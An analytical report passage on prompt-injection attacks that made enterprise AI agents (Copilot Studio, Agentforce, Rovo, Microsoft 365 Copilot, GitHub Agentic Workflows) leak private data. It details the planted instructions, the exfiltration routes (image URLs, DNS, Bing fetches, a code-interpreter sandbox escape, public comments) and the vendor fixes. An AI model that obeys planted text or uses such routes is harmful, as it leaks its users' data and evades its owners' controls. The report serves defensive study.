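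Two of Microsoft's defenses also failed in Capsule's test. A safety check flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left. Data loss prevention software, which monitors for sensitive information leaving a company, did not trigger because the agent sent the message through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorized. Software that checks only whether an action is authorized will not stop a confused deputy like this agent.

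### Whether Microsoft's patch held

Capsule found ShareLeak in late November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed the flaw on December 5, rating its severity at 7.5. Microsoft patched it on its own side on January 15, 2026, so customers had nothing to install. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official catalogue record, followed on January 22.

Claw Times reports that Capsule found the patch had not fully prevented data from leaving, but the evidence for this is thin. Claw Times relies on VentureBeat and CSO Online, and neither describes a leak after January 15. VentureBeat's headline can suggest one because it mentions the patch and then says the data left "anyway". In the article, "anyway" refers to Microsoft's safety check, which flagged the request during Capsule's testing but did not stop it. The article does not date the test. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft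 and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes both companies' flaws as addressed.

Microsoft may therefore have closed this route completely, but that is hard to judge because the published accounts don't explain what it changed. An earlier case is a reason for caution. In July 2025, *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) described another attack that extracted data from a Copilot Studio agent. Microsoft's fix seemed mainly to filter out the prompts already known to work. Such a filter leaves the agent with the same access and outbound channels.

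VentureBeat advises companies whose agents respond to SharePoint forms to check the period from November 24 to January 15 for signs of an attack. They should probably start earlier, because November 24 is only the day Capsule found the flaw. However, STAR Labs' entry records Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw.

### Who should have closed the email route

Salesforce accepted that PipeLeak involved a prompt injection. But according to CSO Online, it called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and said customers could require human approval of an action before the agent carries it out. On this view, a customer who let an agent send email unsupervised had accepted the risk.

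Capsule objected that requiring human approval defeats the purpose of an agent. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," Paz told VentureBeat. Capsule also argued that the defaults were insecure, because a product built for automation should not let outside text redefine an agent's goal.

The first objection seems overstated, because a company could let the agent search and draft freely and require a person's approval only before it sends an email. Paz also sells an alternative that uses small language models to judge each action before the agent takes it. Capsule announced the two flaws and $7 million in funding on the same day. Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, which sells a competing approach, told VentureBeat that judging an agent's intent "cannot always work".

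The objection about defaults is stronger, and Salesforce's own conduct supports it. In August 2025, while it was dealing with ForcedLeak, Salesforce decided that ten of Agentforce's standard actions should require confirmation to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* lists actions such as resetting a password, canceling an order and updating a customer's contact details, but none that sends email. Salesforce also recommended that customers turn on confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves. It had therefore accepted that it should choose safe defaults for some actions, and it is hard to see why sending customer data to strangers should need less protection than canceling an order.

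Salesforce then changed its position, at least in practice. Claw Times reports that after VentureBeat's article appeared, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human approval was now on by default for agents' email actions. The change follows Capsule's argument about defaults, but it still relies on human approval, the remedy Capsule disliked.

The new default can help only if the person approving an email reads it, and a later section covers the evidence on how carefully people do that. PipeLeak is a fairly favorable case because an employee who had asked about one lead would have a good chance of noticing an email to an unfamiliar address that contained the details of many other leads.

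The two vendors also differed in what they told their customers. Microsoft gave its flaw a CVE number, which Capsule called "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. When Capsule published its findings, Salesforce had neither assigned a CVE number to PipeLeak nor issued a public advisory about it. The vendor of an online service installs patches itself, but its customers still need to know about a flaw so that they can check whether anyone used it against them.

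### What closing one channel achieves

Before Salesforce changed the default for email, two research teams had used the same form as a starting point to extract data in different ways. A third team, Zenity Labs, reported another method in June 2026. Zenity, the research arm of a company that secures AI agents, named the method SalesBleed and disclosed it on September 24.

SalesBleed sent data out through the Domain Name System (DNS). Before a computer can contact a website by name, it has to look up the name in DNS, and the lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner can therefore receive data contained in the name, even if the computer never requests a page or an image. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity's technique evaded Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak.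 Salesforce fixed the weakness on August 18, 2026.

Zenity calls SalesBleed a zero-click attack, though the term needs some qualification, as it does for GrafanaGhost. Antipov (2026) notes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the planted instructions stayed inactive in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record.

*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that an attacker could also have used Agentforce to post phishing messages in Slack, the workplace chat program. Staff have some reason to trust a message from their own company's agent, much as an engineer might trust a link in Google's log summary. A defense that only looks for customer data leaving the company could miss this attack.

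Each of Salesforce's fixes was still worth making. The ForcedLeak fix stopped anyone from repeating a theft that had cost $5 to set up, so later researchers had to find a new method. But an attacker needs only one working channel, so the defender has to know about all of them, and a customer can add another at any time by connecting the agent to a new tool.

Limiting agents' email to addresses within the company, as VentureBeat suggests, can still let data out. Microsoft had a similar rule for Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how those messages could contain images from outside servers, so that opening a message could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. The rule would also interfere with a sales agent's work, much of which is writing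 to people outside the company.

Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three abilities is open to this kind of theft. Closing an outbound channel removes the third ability only if no other channel remains. Paz told VentureBeat that most agents in use have all three because the combination makes them useful.

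The fixes Salesforce has described mostly restrict what an agent can send or do. Restricting what it can read would limit the damage through every channel, including undiscovered ones. Zenity's researchers used planted text to request company names and deal sizes, but they say they could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach". In PipeLeak, the employee wanted help with one lead, but the agent could retrieve all of them. If ordinary code had limited the agent to the lead under review, the attacker could have obtained little beyond the form they had submitted.

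Companies often give their agents much wider access than that. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that organizations are cloning human users' accounts for their agents. A salesperson may well need access to every lead over a year, but an agent with a copy of that account has the same access each time it reads a stranger's form.

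## Tickets, wiki pages and email searched by an assistant: Atlassian Rovo and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike the Salesforce agents, which searched sales records, some assistants search almost everything an employee is allowed to read. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, answers questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files and chat history and the company's internal sites. Atlassian's Rovo does the same for Jira, where teams track tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, where they write internal wiki pages. Companies can also connect Rovo to outside services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Atlassian's catalogue of connectors covers more than 50 platforms, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026).

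People buy these assistants because they can search many sources together. The answer to a simple question about a project may be spread over a ticket, two emails and a slide deck, which take time to find by hand.

### Why working access checks are not enough

Suppose a finance manager shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company because that was quicker than listing the five people who needed it. Over-sharing like this can go unnoticed for years, because an employee would have to know about the file or stumble on it. A search assistant can find the file as soon as somebody asks a question it seems relevant to.

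The same assistant also reads text from outsiders, since anyone can email an employee and customers can open support tickets. Security teams could once treat over-sharing and email from strangers as separate problems. Over-sharing was mainly a risk from curious or dishonest colleagues, while strangers' email was a risk of fraud and malware. An assistant that reads both can take instructions from a stranger's email and carry them out on an over-shared spreadsheet.

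Every access check can work correctly while this happens. The software lets the employee read the email because somebody sent it to her, and the spreadsheet because the finance manager shared it with everyone. It doesn't check whether the email's author may learn what the spreadsheet contains. Before the assistant arrived, only the employee could connect the email to the spreadsheet, and she would not have looked up salaries for a stranger.

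*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia considers it a breach of least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the permissions its task needs. An email from outside the organization has very little privilege, so it should not be able to use internal data just because a model reads both. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with high privileges no matter who starts it, which makes it another confused deputy.

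An outsider may not need a separate way to get the data out. In June 2025, Willison discussed a report about Atlassian's MCP server, which lets external assistants work with Jira and Confluence. An outsider could put instructions in a support ticket, and an assistant could carry them out with an insider's privileges, then post internal data in a reply on the same ticket, where the outsider could read it. Willison found it hard to say what Atlassian could fix, since the product was meant to read tickets, read internal data and post replies.

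### Rovo and the web-search setting

In August 2026, researchers published two findings about Rovo within days of each other. They are easy to confuse, but Atlassian responded to them very differently.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which an employee uploaded a document that looked like a guide to managing a backlog of tasks and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the task required, but it also followed instructions hidden in the document. It added what it found to the web address of a site the attacker controlled, then opened that address, so the attacker could read the tickets and documents in the site's logs. Rovo did not ask for approval, and an employee who returned to the chat later saw suggested ticket updates and no trace of the leak.

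Rovo opened the address with a tool for retrieving web pages. PromptArmor found that nothing stopped this tool from opening an address the agent had composed. An ordinary program could have blocked such addresses, for instance by allowing only those the user had typed or a search had returned.

The attack also worked when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organization. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web, but Rovo could still use the tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have believed that the setting cut Rovo off from outside websites, and a threat model based on that belief would have omitted an outbound channel.

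- **Who could write the text:** the author of any document that an employee might find online and upload.
- **What brought it before the model:** the employee's upload, together with a request to organize tickets.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** read whatever the employee could read in Atlassian's products and connected services, and open web addresses.
- **How the effect left the system:** in a web address that Rovo opened.
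- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** letting staff keep outsiders' documents and tickets beside internal ones, for people to read.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, although the employee in its test had to upload the file. It says the instructions would work from any source, including support tickets, web pages and connected services. That is very likely, given how such assistants work, but the published test shows only an uploaded file. The difference affects how urgent the problem is for a company, because warning employees about strange files would not stop an attack through support tickets.

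PromptArmor also noticed that Rovo displayed images referenced in the model's answers, which would give an attacker a second way to get data out. GrafanaGhost and ForcedLeak used the same method.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on May 23, 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers. They say they followed up several times over more than two months and heard nothing further. They published because Rovo "remains vulnerable".

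### RovoBlast, a link that carries a prompt

The second finding, from researchers at the data security company Varonis, was that an attacker could put a request to the assistant in a link to Rovo's real address and send the link to an employee, without planting a document. Rovo let links fill in its chat box, as many websites do with text fields such as search boxes.

The employee would normally be logged in already, so one click was enough to start the attack. Mascellino reports that Rovo showed no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not mark the conversation as started by a link. The attacker did not need to know the name of the employee's organization, since Atlassian's servers would supply a default. Varonis described the guardrails around untrusted prompts as "almost non-existent".

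To get data out, Varonis used Rovo's built-in agent for research on the open web, which could browse websites over several steps without supervision. In a single run, the agent could retrieve internal material, rework it and post it somewhere public, leaving an audit trail that resembled ordinary research.

The Hacker News (2026) describes another demonstration of the link flaw, disclosed through Bugcrowd, a service that passes researchers' reports to companies. The researcher extracted a private API key, a kind of password for programs, from a Confluence page through the address of an image. Whoever pasted the key there presumably meant to help colleagues, but this over-sharing let everyone who could open the page use it.

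- **Who could write the text:** anyone who could get an employee to click a link.
- **What brought it before the model:** the click, which opened Rovo with the attacker's request in the chat box.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** read whatever the employee could read, and browse the web through the research agent.
- **How the effect left the system:** in something the research agent posted to an outside site or, in the Bugcrowd demonstration, in the address of an image.
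- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** letting a link fill in a text field, on the understanding that the text would at most produce a page of search results.

Atlassian fixed the link flaw on July 8, 2026, before Varonis published its account on August 7. The Hacker News says neither disclosure makes clear whether the fix also affected the route through planted content, and it found no update to PromptArmor's report by August 8. PromptArmor described Rovo as still vulnerable almost a month after the fix. If its researchers retested Rovo before publishing, the fix had not closed the planted-content route.

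Rovo's customers cannot remove the assistant completely. Varonis therefore recommends reducing what it can reach by disconnecting unused services, turning off browsing agents where teams do not need them, and keeping legal, personnel, finance and incident-response material away from it. Following this advice would also have limited the damage from PromptArmor's attack, for which customers had no fix.

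### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a longer public record. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that an outsider could exploit by emailing instructions to an employee, who did not have to open the email. When she later asked Copilot about something else, its search might retrieve the email along with internal documents. Copilot would then follow the instructions and put sensitive data into the web address of an image, and her browser would send out that data when it requested the image.

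The attack depended on Copilot finding the email, so the researchers wrote a long message that covered many common workplace subjects. The term "zero-click" is accurate, but the attacker still had to wait for someone to ask Copilot a suitable question. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot worked.

Microsoft had several defenses, and the attack got past all of them. One was a classifier, a model trained to recognize planted instructions before they reached Copilot. Ravia writes that the email's instructions could easily pass for a request to its human recipient, which makes this kind of detection inherently difficult. Another defense removed outside links from answers but did not recognize every way of writing one. A content security policy limited images to approved domains, but some of those domains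 belonged to Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore contacted an approved server, which passed the data on. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the researchers could make it leave out the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, also attributes the attack to a chain of several bypasses.

Anything in Copilot's context, the sequence of tokens the model was working from, could leak. That included the chat so far, any emails or files Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organization. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent such a leak.

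Aim had reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (TechRadar, *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*). Microsoft told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. The published accounts do not describe the repair in detail, so it is hard to know whether Microsoft blocked this particular email, closed the route through its own services, or changed how Copilot treats email from outside.

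### SearchLeak

Varonis disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. It affected Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. As in RovoBlast, the instructions arrived in a link. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the part of the link meant for a search query went straight to the model, which could treat it as instructions.

Taler had already used this technique against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt. According to The Next Web, Taler reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The technique also worked in the enterprise product, where Varonis had expected stronger protection.

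The data then leaked through two older kinds of web flaw. First, Microsoft's software wrapped the model's answer so that the browser would display any markup as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser had been showing the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. Second, the request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address to analyze the picture. Engineers have known about this second flaw, called server-side request forgery, for more than a decade.

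In a demonstration, Varonis stole an email's subject line, which contained a security code. Such codes can let an attacker into other accounts. Taler writes that the attacker effectively inherits the victim's access, so the same method could expose meeting notes, salary information, earnings reports or acquisition plans, depending on what Copilot had indexed.

Microsoft patched the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. Taler says that Microsoft gave it a maximum severity rating of critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the basis that no interaction was necessary, even though the attack begins with a click.

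Requiring a click did little to hinder the attack, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and tools that block phishing sites let it through. Taler advises users to look closely at long links to Microsoft 365 services, but many legitimate ones are also long, and few people could tell the difference. The advice to developers is better. They should clean each part of an answer before the browser displays it, and treat any approved domain that fetches addresses for other people as a possible way for data to leak out.

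### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which Cato Networks published on December 3, 2026, describes three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research came from the same team as EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, the attacks began with an email that could stay unread until Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request, but they differed in how they got the data out.

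One attack again used an image in Copilot's answer to send data out through Bing. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak, which needed at least one click, got data out in a similar way. Cato sent its reports to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, 2026, after Varonis had described SearchLeak as patched. Microsoft's earlier fix therefore seems to have left some route through Bing open. Bing was also on the list of approved domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak a year earlier.

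Another used Copilot's ability to save Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, which could contain a link with confidential data in it. When Microsoft's servers later processed the file, they contacted the linked address. Antipov reports that in tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. An investigator who checked only the employee's browser requests would have found no sign of the leak.

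The third went through the code interpreter, which lets Copilot run small programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave this environment, but Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Copilot could reach the internet in a way that customers who relied on the documentation had reason to think impossible, much as Rovo could after administrators had turned off its web search. The interpreter is also available to agents built in Copilot Studio, the product involved in ShareLeak, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

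Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the Bing route on November 15, again on its own servers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives these dates and the CVE numbers: CVE-2026-78501 for the code interpreter, CVE-2026-124132 for the files and CVE-2026-124115 for the image. The code-interpreter flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, revised from 7.4, according to Antipov. The full CVE entries for the other two had not appeared when Cato published.

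The table gives the five facts for the three disclosures.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could write the text** | Anyone who could email an employee | Anyone who could get an employee to click a link | Anyone who could email an employee |
| **What brought it before the model** | A question for which Copilot retrieved the email | The click | A question for which Copilot retrieved the email |
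| **What the assistant had permission to do** | Read what the employee could read, and show images | Search the employee's mail, calendar and files, and show images | Read what the employee could read, show images, create files and run code |
| **How the effect left the system** | In an image address, through a Microsoft service | In an image address, through Bing | Through Bing, through a generated file, or directly from the code interpreter |
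| **Which older design decision had been safe until then** | Accepting email from anyone, for the recipient to read | Letting a link fill in a search query | Accepting email from anyone, for the recipient to read |

### Research or a campaign

Some headlines gave the impression that criminals were using ReLeak. The headline of the TechRadar article *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) mentions a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". In security reporting, "campaign" usually means a series of real attacks by the same group.

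Cato's team created the ReLeak attacks to find vulnerabilities and develop defenses, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a Portuguese summary of BleepingComputer's reporting. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks, and Microsoft had already fixed all three flaws. Cato cannot see every company's systems, so someone else may have found the same routes earlier, but there is no evidence of a campaign.

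Attackers could copy the researchers' methods, which involved directing AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. EchoLeak took people about three months of study. Nobody has published a comparable figure for ReLeak, but if agents make this work much faster, vendors will have less time between adding a feature and somebody finding a way to misuse it.

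### One weakness or several

Several people who followed these disclosures see the same weakness in each of them. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short post about Ravia's article, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Zenity traces the use of images to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, and argues that patches cannot remove such risks completely. Aim's researchers told Fortune that EchoLeak came from a fundamental design flaw in agents. Aim, Cato and Zenity all sell protection against these attacks, so they benefit if customers think vendors' patches are not enough. Willison and the NCSC do not have that interest, and the NCSC reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection in general.

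The argument that these were several separate flaws rests mostly on the different ways data could get out. A filter missed some links, a protection started too late, a search engine fetched web addresses at strangers' request, and a code environment leaked data. Microsoft corrected each of these mistakes. Taler stresses that every step in the SearchLeak chain was necessary, so correcting any one of them would have stopped that attack.

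SearchLeak also differs from EchoLeak and ReLeak in how the attacker's text reaches Copilot. In those two, Copilot treated part of a retrieved email as an instruction. SearchLeak put the attacker's text where the employee's own request belongs, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have followed it. This weakness is easier to fix because the software can detect that the text came from a link. It can then show the text to the employee and wait for her to send it, or treat it only as search terms.

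EchoLeak and ReLeak appear to be one recurring weakness with a changing set of routes for getting data out, while SearchLeak appears to be a separate, more conventional flaw that used similar routes. The strongest evidence that EchoLeak and ReLeak share a weakness is that the same team got in through an unread email twice, more than a year apart, although Microsoft had changed its defenses in between. Two of ReLeak's three routes depended on Copilot creating files or running code, so a vendor's new features can add routes much as a customer's new tools can.

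Outsiders can't tell whether Copilot's defenses improved a little or not at all between 2025 and 2026, because they don't know how many attacks failed in each year. Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made", but researchers publish the attacks that work, and Cato's agents evidently met refusals along the way.

Companies can reduce what the assistant can read without settling this question first. Correcting the permissions on the salary spreadsheet would protect it from all of these attacks and from curious colleagues. Better permissions would not have protected the security code in Varonis's demonstration, because it was in the employee's own mailbox, where she needed it. To protect the code, a company would have to keep the assistant out of the mailbox or keep strangers' messages out of its searches, but many people want an assistant so that it can deal with their email.

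## Public issues read by an assistant with access to private code: GitHub

To get data out of Copilot or Rovo, attackers needed something like an image address, a generated file or a browsing tool. Extracting data is easier when an assistant replies to strangers in public, because its normal replies can carry the data out. Some assistants reply publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

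GitHub keeps each project in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has chosen can read a private one. Many companies have both kinds in one account, which GitHub calls an organization. A company might publish a free library for its customers and keep the code of its paid product private.

Anyone with a free GitHub account can usually post on a public repository. They can open an issue, which is a post with a title and body that reports a bug or requests a feature. They can also discuss issues in the comments, or open a pull request, which proposes a code change for the maintainers to accept or reject. Open-source projects depend on this because strangers find and fix many of their bugs.

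Maintainers automate much of the routine work with GitHub Actions. They write a workflow, a list of steps that runs whenever a certain event happens. For example, a workflow might test the code in each new pull request. GitHub gives each run a short-lived token, a kind of password for programs, to act on the repository. According to OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, attackers want to take over workflows because the token may let them change the project's code and because workflows often hold longer-lived passwords for other services.

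### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows adds an AI agent to this system. It became available in February 2026, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. Maintainers describe a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out. Settings at the top of the workflow file determine what starts the workflow and which tools and permissions the agent has.

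In July 2026 Noma Security, which also disclosed GrafanaGhost and ForcedLeak, disclosed an attack on such a workflow. According to Levi's *GitLost*, the workflow started when an issue was assigned to someone, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer, but it also contained instructions for the agent. An automation assigned the issue, and the workflow started. The agent fetched the README, a project's introductory document, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards against this did not prevent the leak.

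SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the issue also targeted a third repository, which had no README to leak, and that nobody had to approve the agent's actions.

- **Who could write the text:** anyone with a GitHub account, since the repository was public.
- **What brought it before the model:** an automation that assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
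- **What the assistant had permission to do:** read public and private repositories across the organization, and post comments.
- **How the effect left the system:** in a public comment on the same issue.
- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** letting strangers post issues in an organization that also held private code, on the understanding that staff would read and answer them.

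### Which permissions were defaults

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to how the agent was set up. A September 2026 copy of GitHub's documentation helps separate GitHub's choices from the deployer's.

| | GitHub's default | Noma's workflow |
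|---|---|---|
| **Reading other repositories** | No access | Access to public and private ones across the organization |
| **Posting comments** | Off until a maintainer enables it | On |
| **Strangers' posts on public projects** | Removed before the agent sees them | The agent read the planted issue |
| **Human approval before posting** | Optional | None |

The deployer's most important choice was to give the agent access to other repositories. GitHub's automatic token works only in the current repository, so a maintainer must create a personal access token and add it to the workflow for the agent to read others. An older copy of GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes this access as "Not by default". Without the added token, the agent could have followed the planted instructions but would have had no private README to post.

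It is less clear why GitHub's filter on strangers' posts, called integrity filtering, did not protect the private repository. On public projects, the filter normally lets the agent see only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. It may not have been active when Noma ran its test, the workflow may have switched it off, or the researchers' account may have counted as trusted.

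Many maintainers will have a good reason to loosen the filter, since a workflow that sorts issues is of little use if it can't read the ones from strangers. GitHub tells maintainers in its documentation to turn the filter off for this and other workflows that need to see everyone's posts, such as spam detection. GitHub's example of a repository maintenance assistant lowers the filter so that the agent can read issues from first-time contributors. The default is sensible, but the maintainers most likely to change it are those whose agents will read the most text from strangers.

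GitHub's default for which repositories an agent may read is harder to defend. Maintainers can list the repositories, and according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, this list can only narrow the access that a token gives. But if they leave the list out, it defaults to every repository the token can reach. A maintainer who adds a broad token to reach one extra repository, without adding a list, therefore gives the agent access to all the others the token covers. Requiring maintainers to name each private repository would be safer.

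Each choice in Noma's workflow was probably defensible on its own. An agent that answers questions about a public library may give better answers if it can read related code, and it has to post comments to answer. The danger came from combining the two. GitHub could warn maintainers when they add a broad token to a workflow that replies to public issues.

### What GitHub's other defenses could catch

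GitHub had planned for this general kind of attack. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, presents a threat model for these workflows and four principles: use several layers of defense, do not trust agents with secrets, check everything an agent writes before it takes effect, and log everything. In GitHub Actions, "secrets" usually means passwords and keys, so the second principle doesn't obviously cover private code or documents.

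The third principle is the most relevant to GitLost. The agent normally runs with read-only permissions. To post a comment, it writes a request, and a separate job cleans the text and posts it. The cleaning removes passwords and filters links to unapproved domains, which might well have stopped the image addresses used in ForcedLeak. But a private README can be ordinary prose, with nothing in the text to show that it came from a private repository.

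When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview on June 11, 2026, it also described a "dedicated threat detection job" that scans proposed changes before the system applies them. The scan looks for signs of prompt injection, among other things. Maintainers can disable it, and it is unclear whether the scan was on in Noma's test.

GitHub still keeps outsiders out of private repositories, and its built-in token would have kept this agent out too. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), therefore goes too far when he argues that a private repository "was never a security boundary" and protected code only while every reader was an employee. He also advises assuming that one well-written issue could make public anything an agent can read, which is reasonable for an agent that posts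 public comments.

### How GitHub responded

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub knew Noma would publish but did not respond to The Register's questions. Noma considered the flaw impossible to fix in code and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning as of July 8.

Forkast agrees that GitHub issued no CVE number, security advisory or public statement, but reports that the company updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. If both accounts are right, the update came after The Next Web's article. The September documentation does explain that reading other repositories requires an additional token, but that point was already in GitHub's older FAQ.

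Nobody had reported a real attack using GitLost by September 7, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026). Noma's test shows that the attack can work, but not how many organizations had workflows with the same combination of permissions, so it is hard to say how serious the flaw was in practice.

A change made before the disclosure may have reduced the risk. Maintainers used to need a personal access token to run these workflows, but since June 11 the built-in token has been enough (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). GitHub presented this as a way to avoid managing long-lived tokens. It also means that a maintainer who wants the agent to work in only one repository no longer has to create a token that might also give access to others.

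GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in November 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that handling writes in separate jobs does not protect workflows in which teams give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs. Safety still depends on how each team configures its workflow.

### Earlier warnings

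More than a year earlier, in May 2025, Invariant Labs had disclosed much the same leak on GitHub. It involved GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an outside assistant read and write on GitHub with a user's permissions. Willison explains in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that an issue in a public repository could lead the assistant to collect private information about the user and publish it in a pull request. BeyondMachines (2025) advised users to limit an assistant to the repositories it needs, a restriction that would also have prevented GitLost.

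mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the agent in Noma's test read the private file through the same MCP server, this time in read-only mode. That mode stopped the server from writing anything to GitHub, but the workflow had another way to post comments.

In the 2025 attack, a user had to ask an assistant to look at the issues and might have noticed it opening private repositories. The newer attack targeted an agentic workflow, which can start on its own while nobody is watching.

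Also in May 2025, Legit Security reported a flaw in Duo, the AI assistant of GitHub's competitor GitLab. An outsider could hide text in a project that made Duo leak private source code through the way the browser displayed its answers. GitLab fixed the display. Legit Security later found a similar flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, which Cross lists with a CVSS score of 9.6.

In December 2025, Aikido Security described prompt injections against automated workflows that ran coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. According to Cross, at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. The real attack on the coding tool Cline, covered in a later section, also involved a workflow that let an agent read issues filed by strangers.

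### A campaign that needed no AI

The security company Radware found at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden commands, aimed at 61 repositories. Most appeared on September 1, 2026. On the programmers' site DEV Community, rulestack published a short program that checks workflows for the mistake the attackers were looking for.

The commands hidden in the GitHub issue were meant for a shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer. They look a lot like prompt injection, but no language model had to read them. They could work only where a workflow pasted the text of a post into shell code.

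A maintainer can easily introduce the flaw by writing a workflow step that prints the title of each new issue. GitHub inserts the title into the script before the shell reads the script, so the shell processes the title as part of the maintainer's code. If the title contains characters that have a special meaning in the shell, part of it can run as a command. GitHub Security Lab warns that an attacker could then try to steal the repository's passwords or a token that can change its code. SQL injection works the same way in a database.

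The maintainer can also fix the problem completely by putting the title in an environment variable, a named value that the script looks up while it is running. This works much like a parameterized query. dlemstra, a developer who made this change to a script that handled untrusted log text, explains that it works because the text no longer becomes part of the program's source before the computer interprets it. The value can then safely contain anything an attacker writes, as long as the script treats it only as text.

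Many organizations have not made such repairs. Datadog Security Labs found in 2026 that 38 percent of organizations had at least one workflow open to this kind of injection or to a related problem with the events that start workflows. On March 1, Openwall (2026) published a warning about "hackerbot-claw", an automated campaign that was scanning public repositories for unsafe workflows. InfoQ (2026) counted five successful attacks. Two used text pasted into shell code, and three used workflows that ran code from a stranger's pull request with too many privileges. Datadog describes the campaign as AI-powered, but the AI was the attacker's, and it exploited conventional flaws.

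Passing the issue through an environment variable would not have stopped GitLost. The variable keeps the shell from executing the issue's text, but the model still reads that text in its prompt and may follow instructions in it. No comparable fix exists for that step. GitLost also depended on a token that gave access to far more than the task needed. This is a familiar problem, and a maintainer can solve it by using a narrower token.

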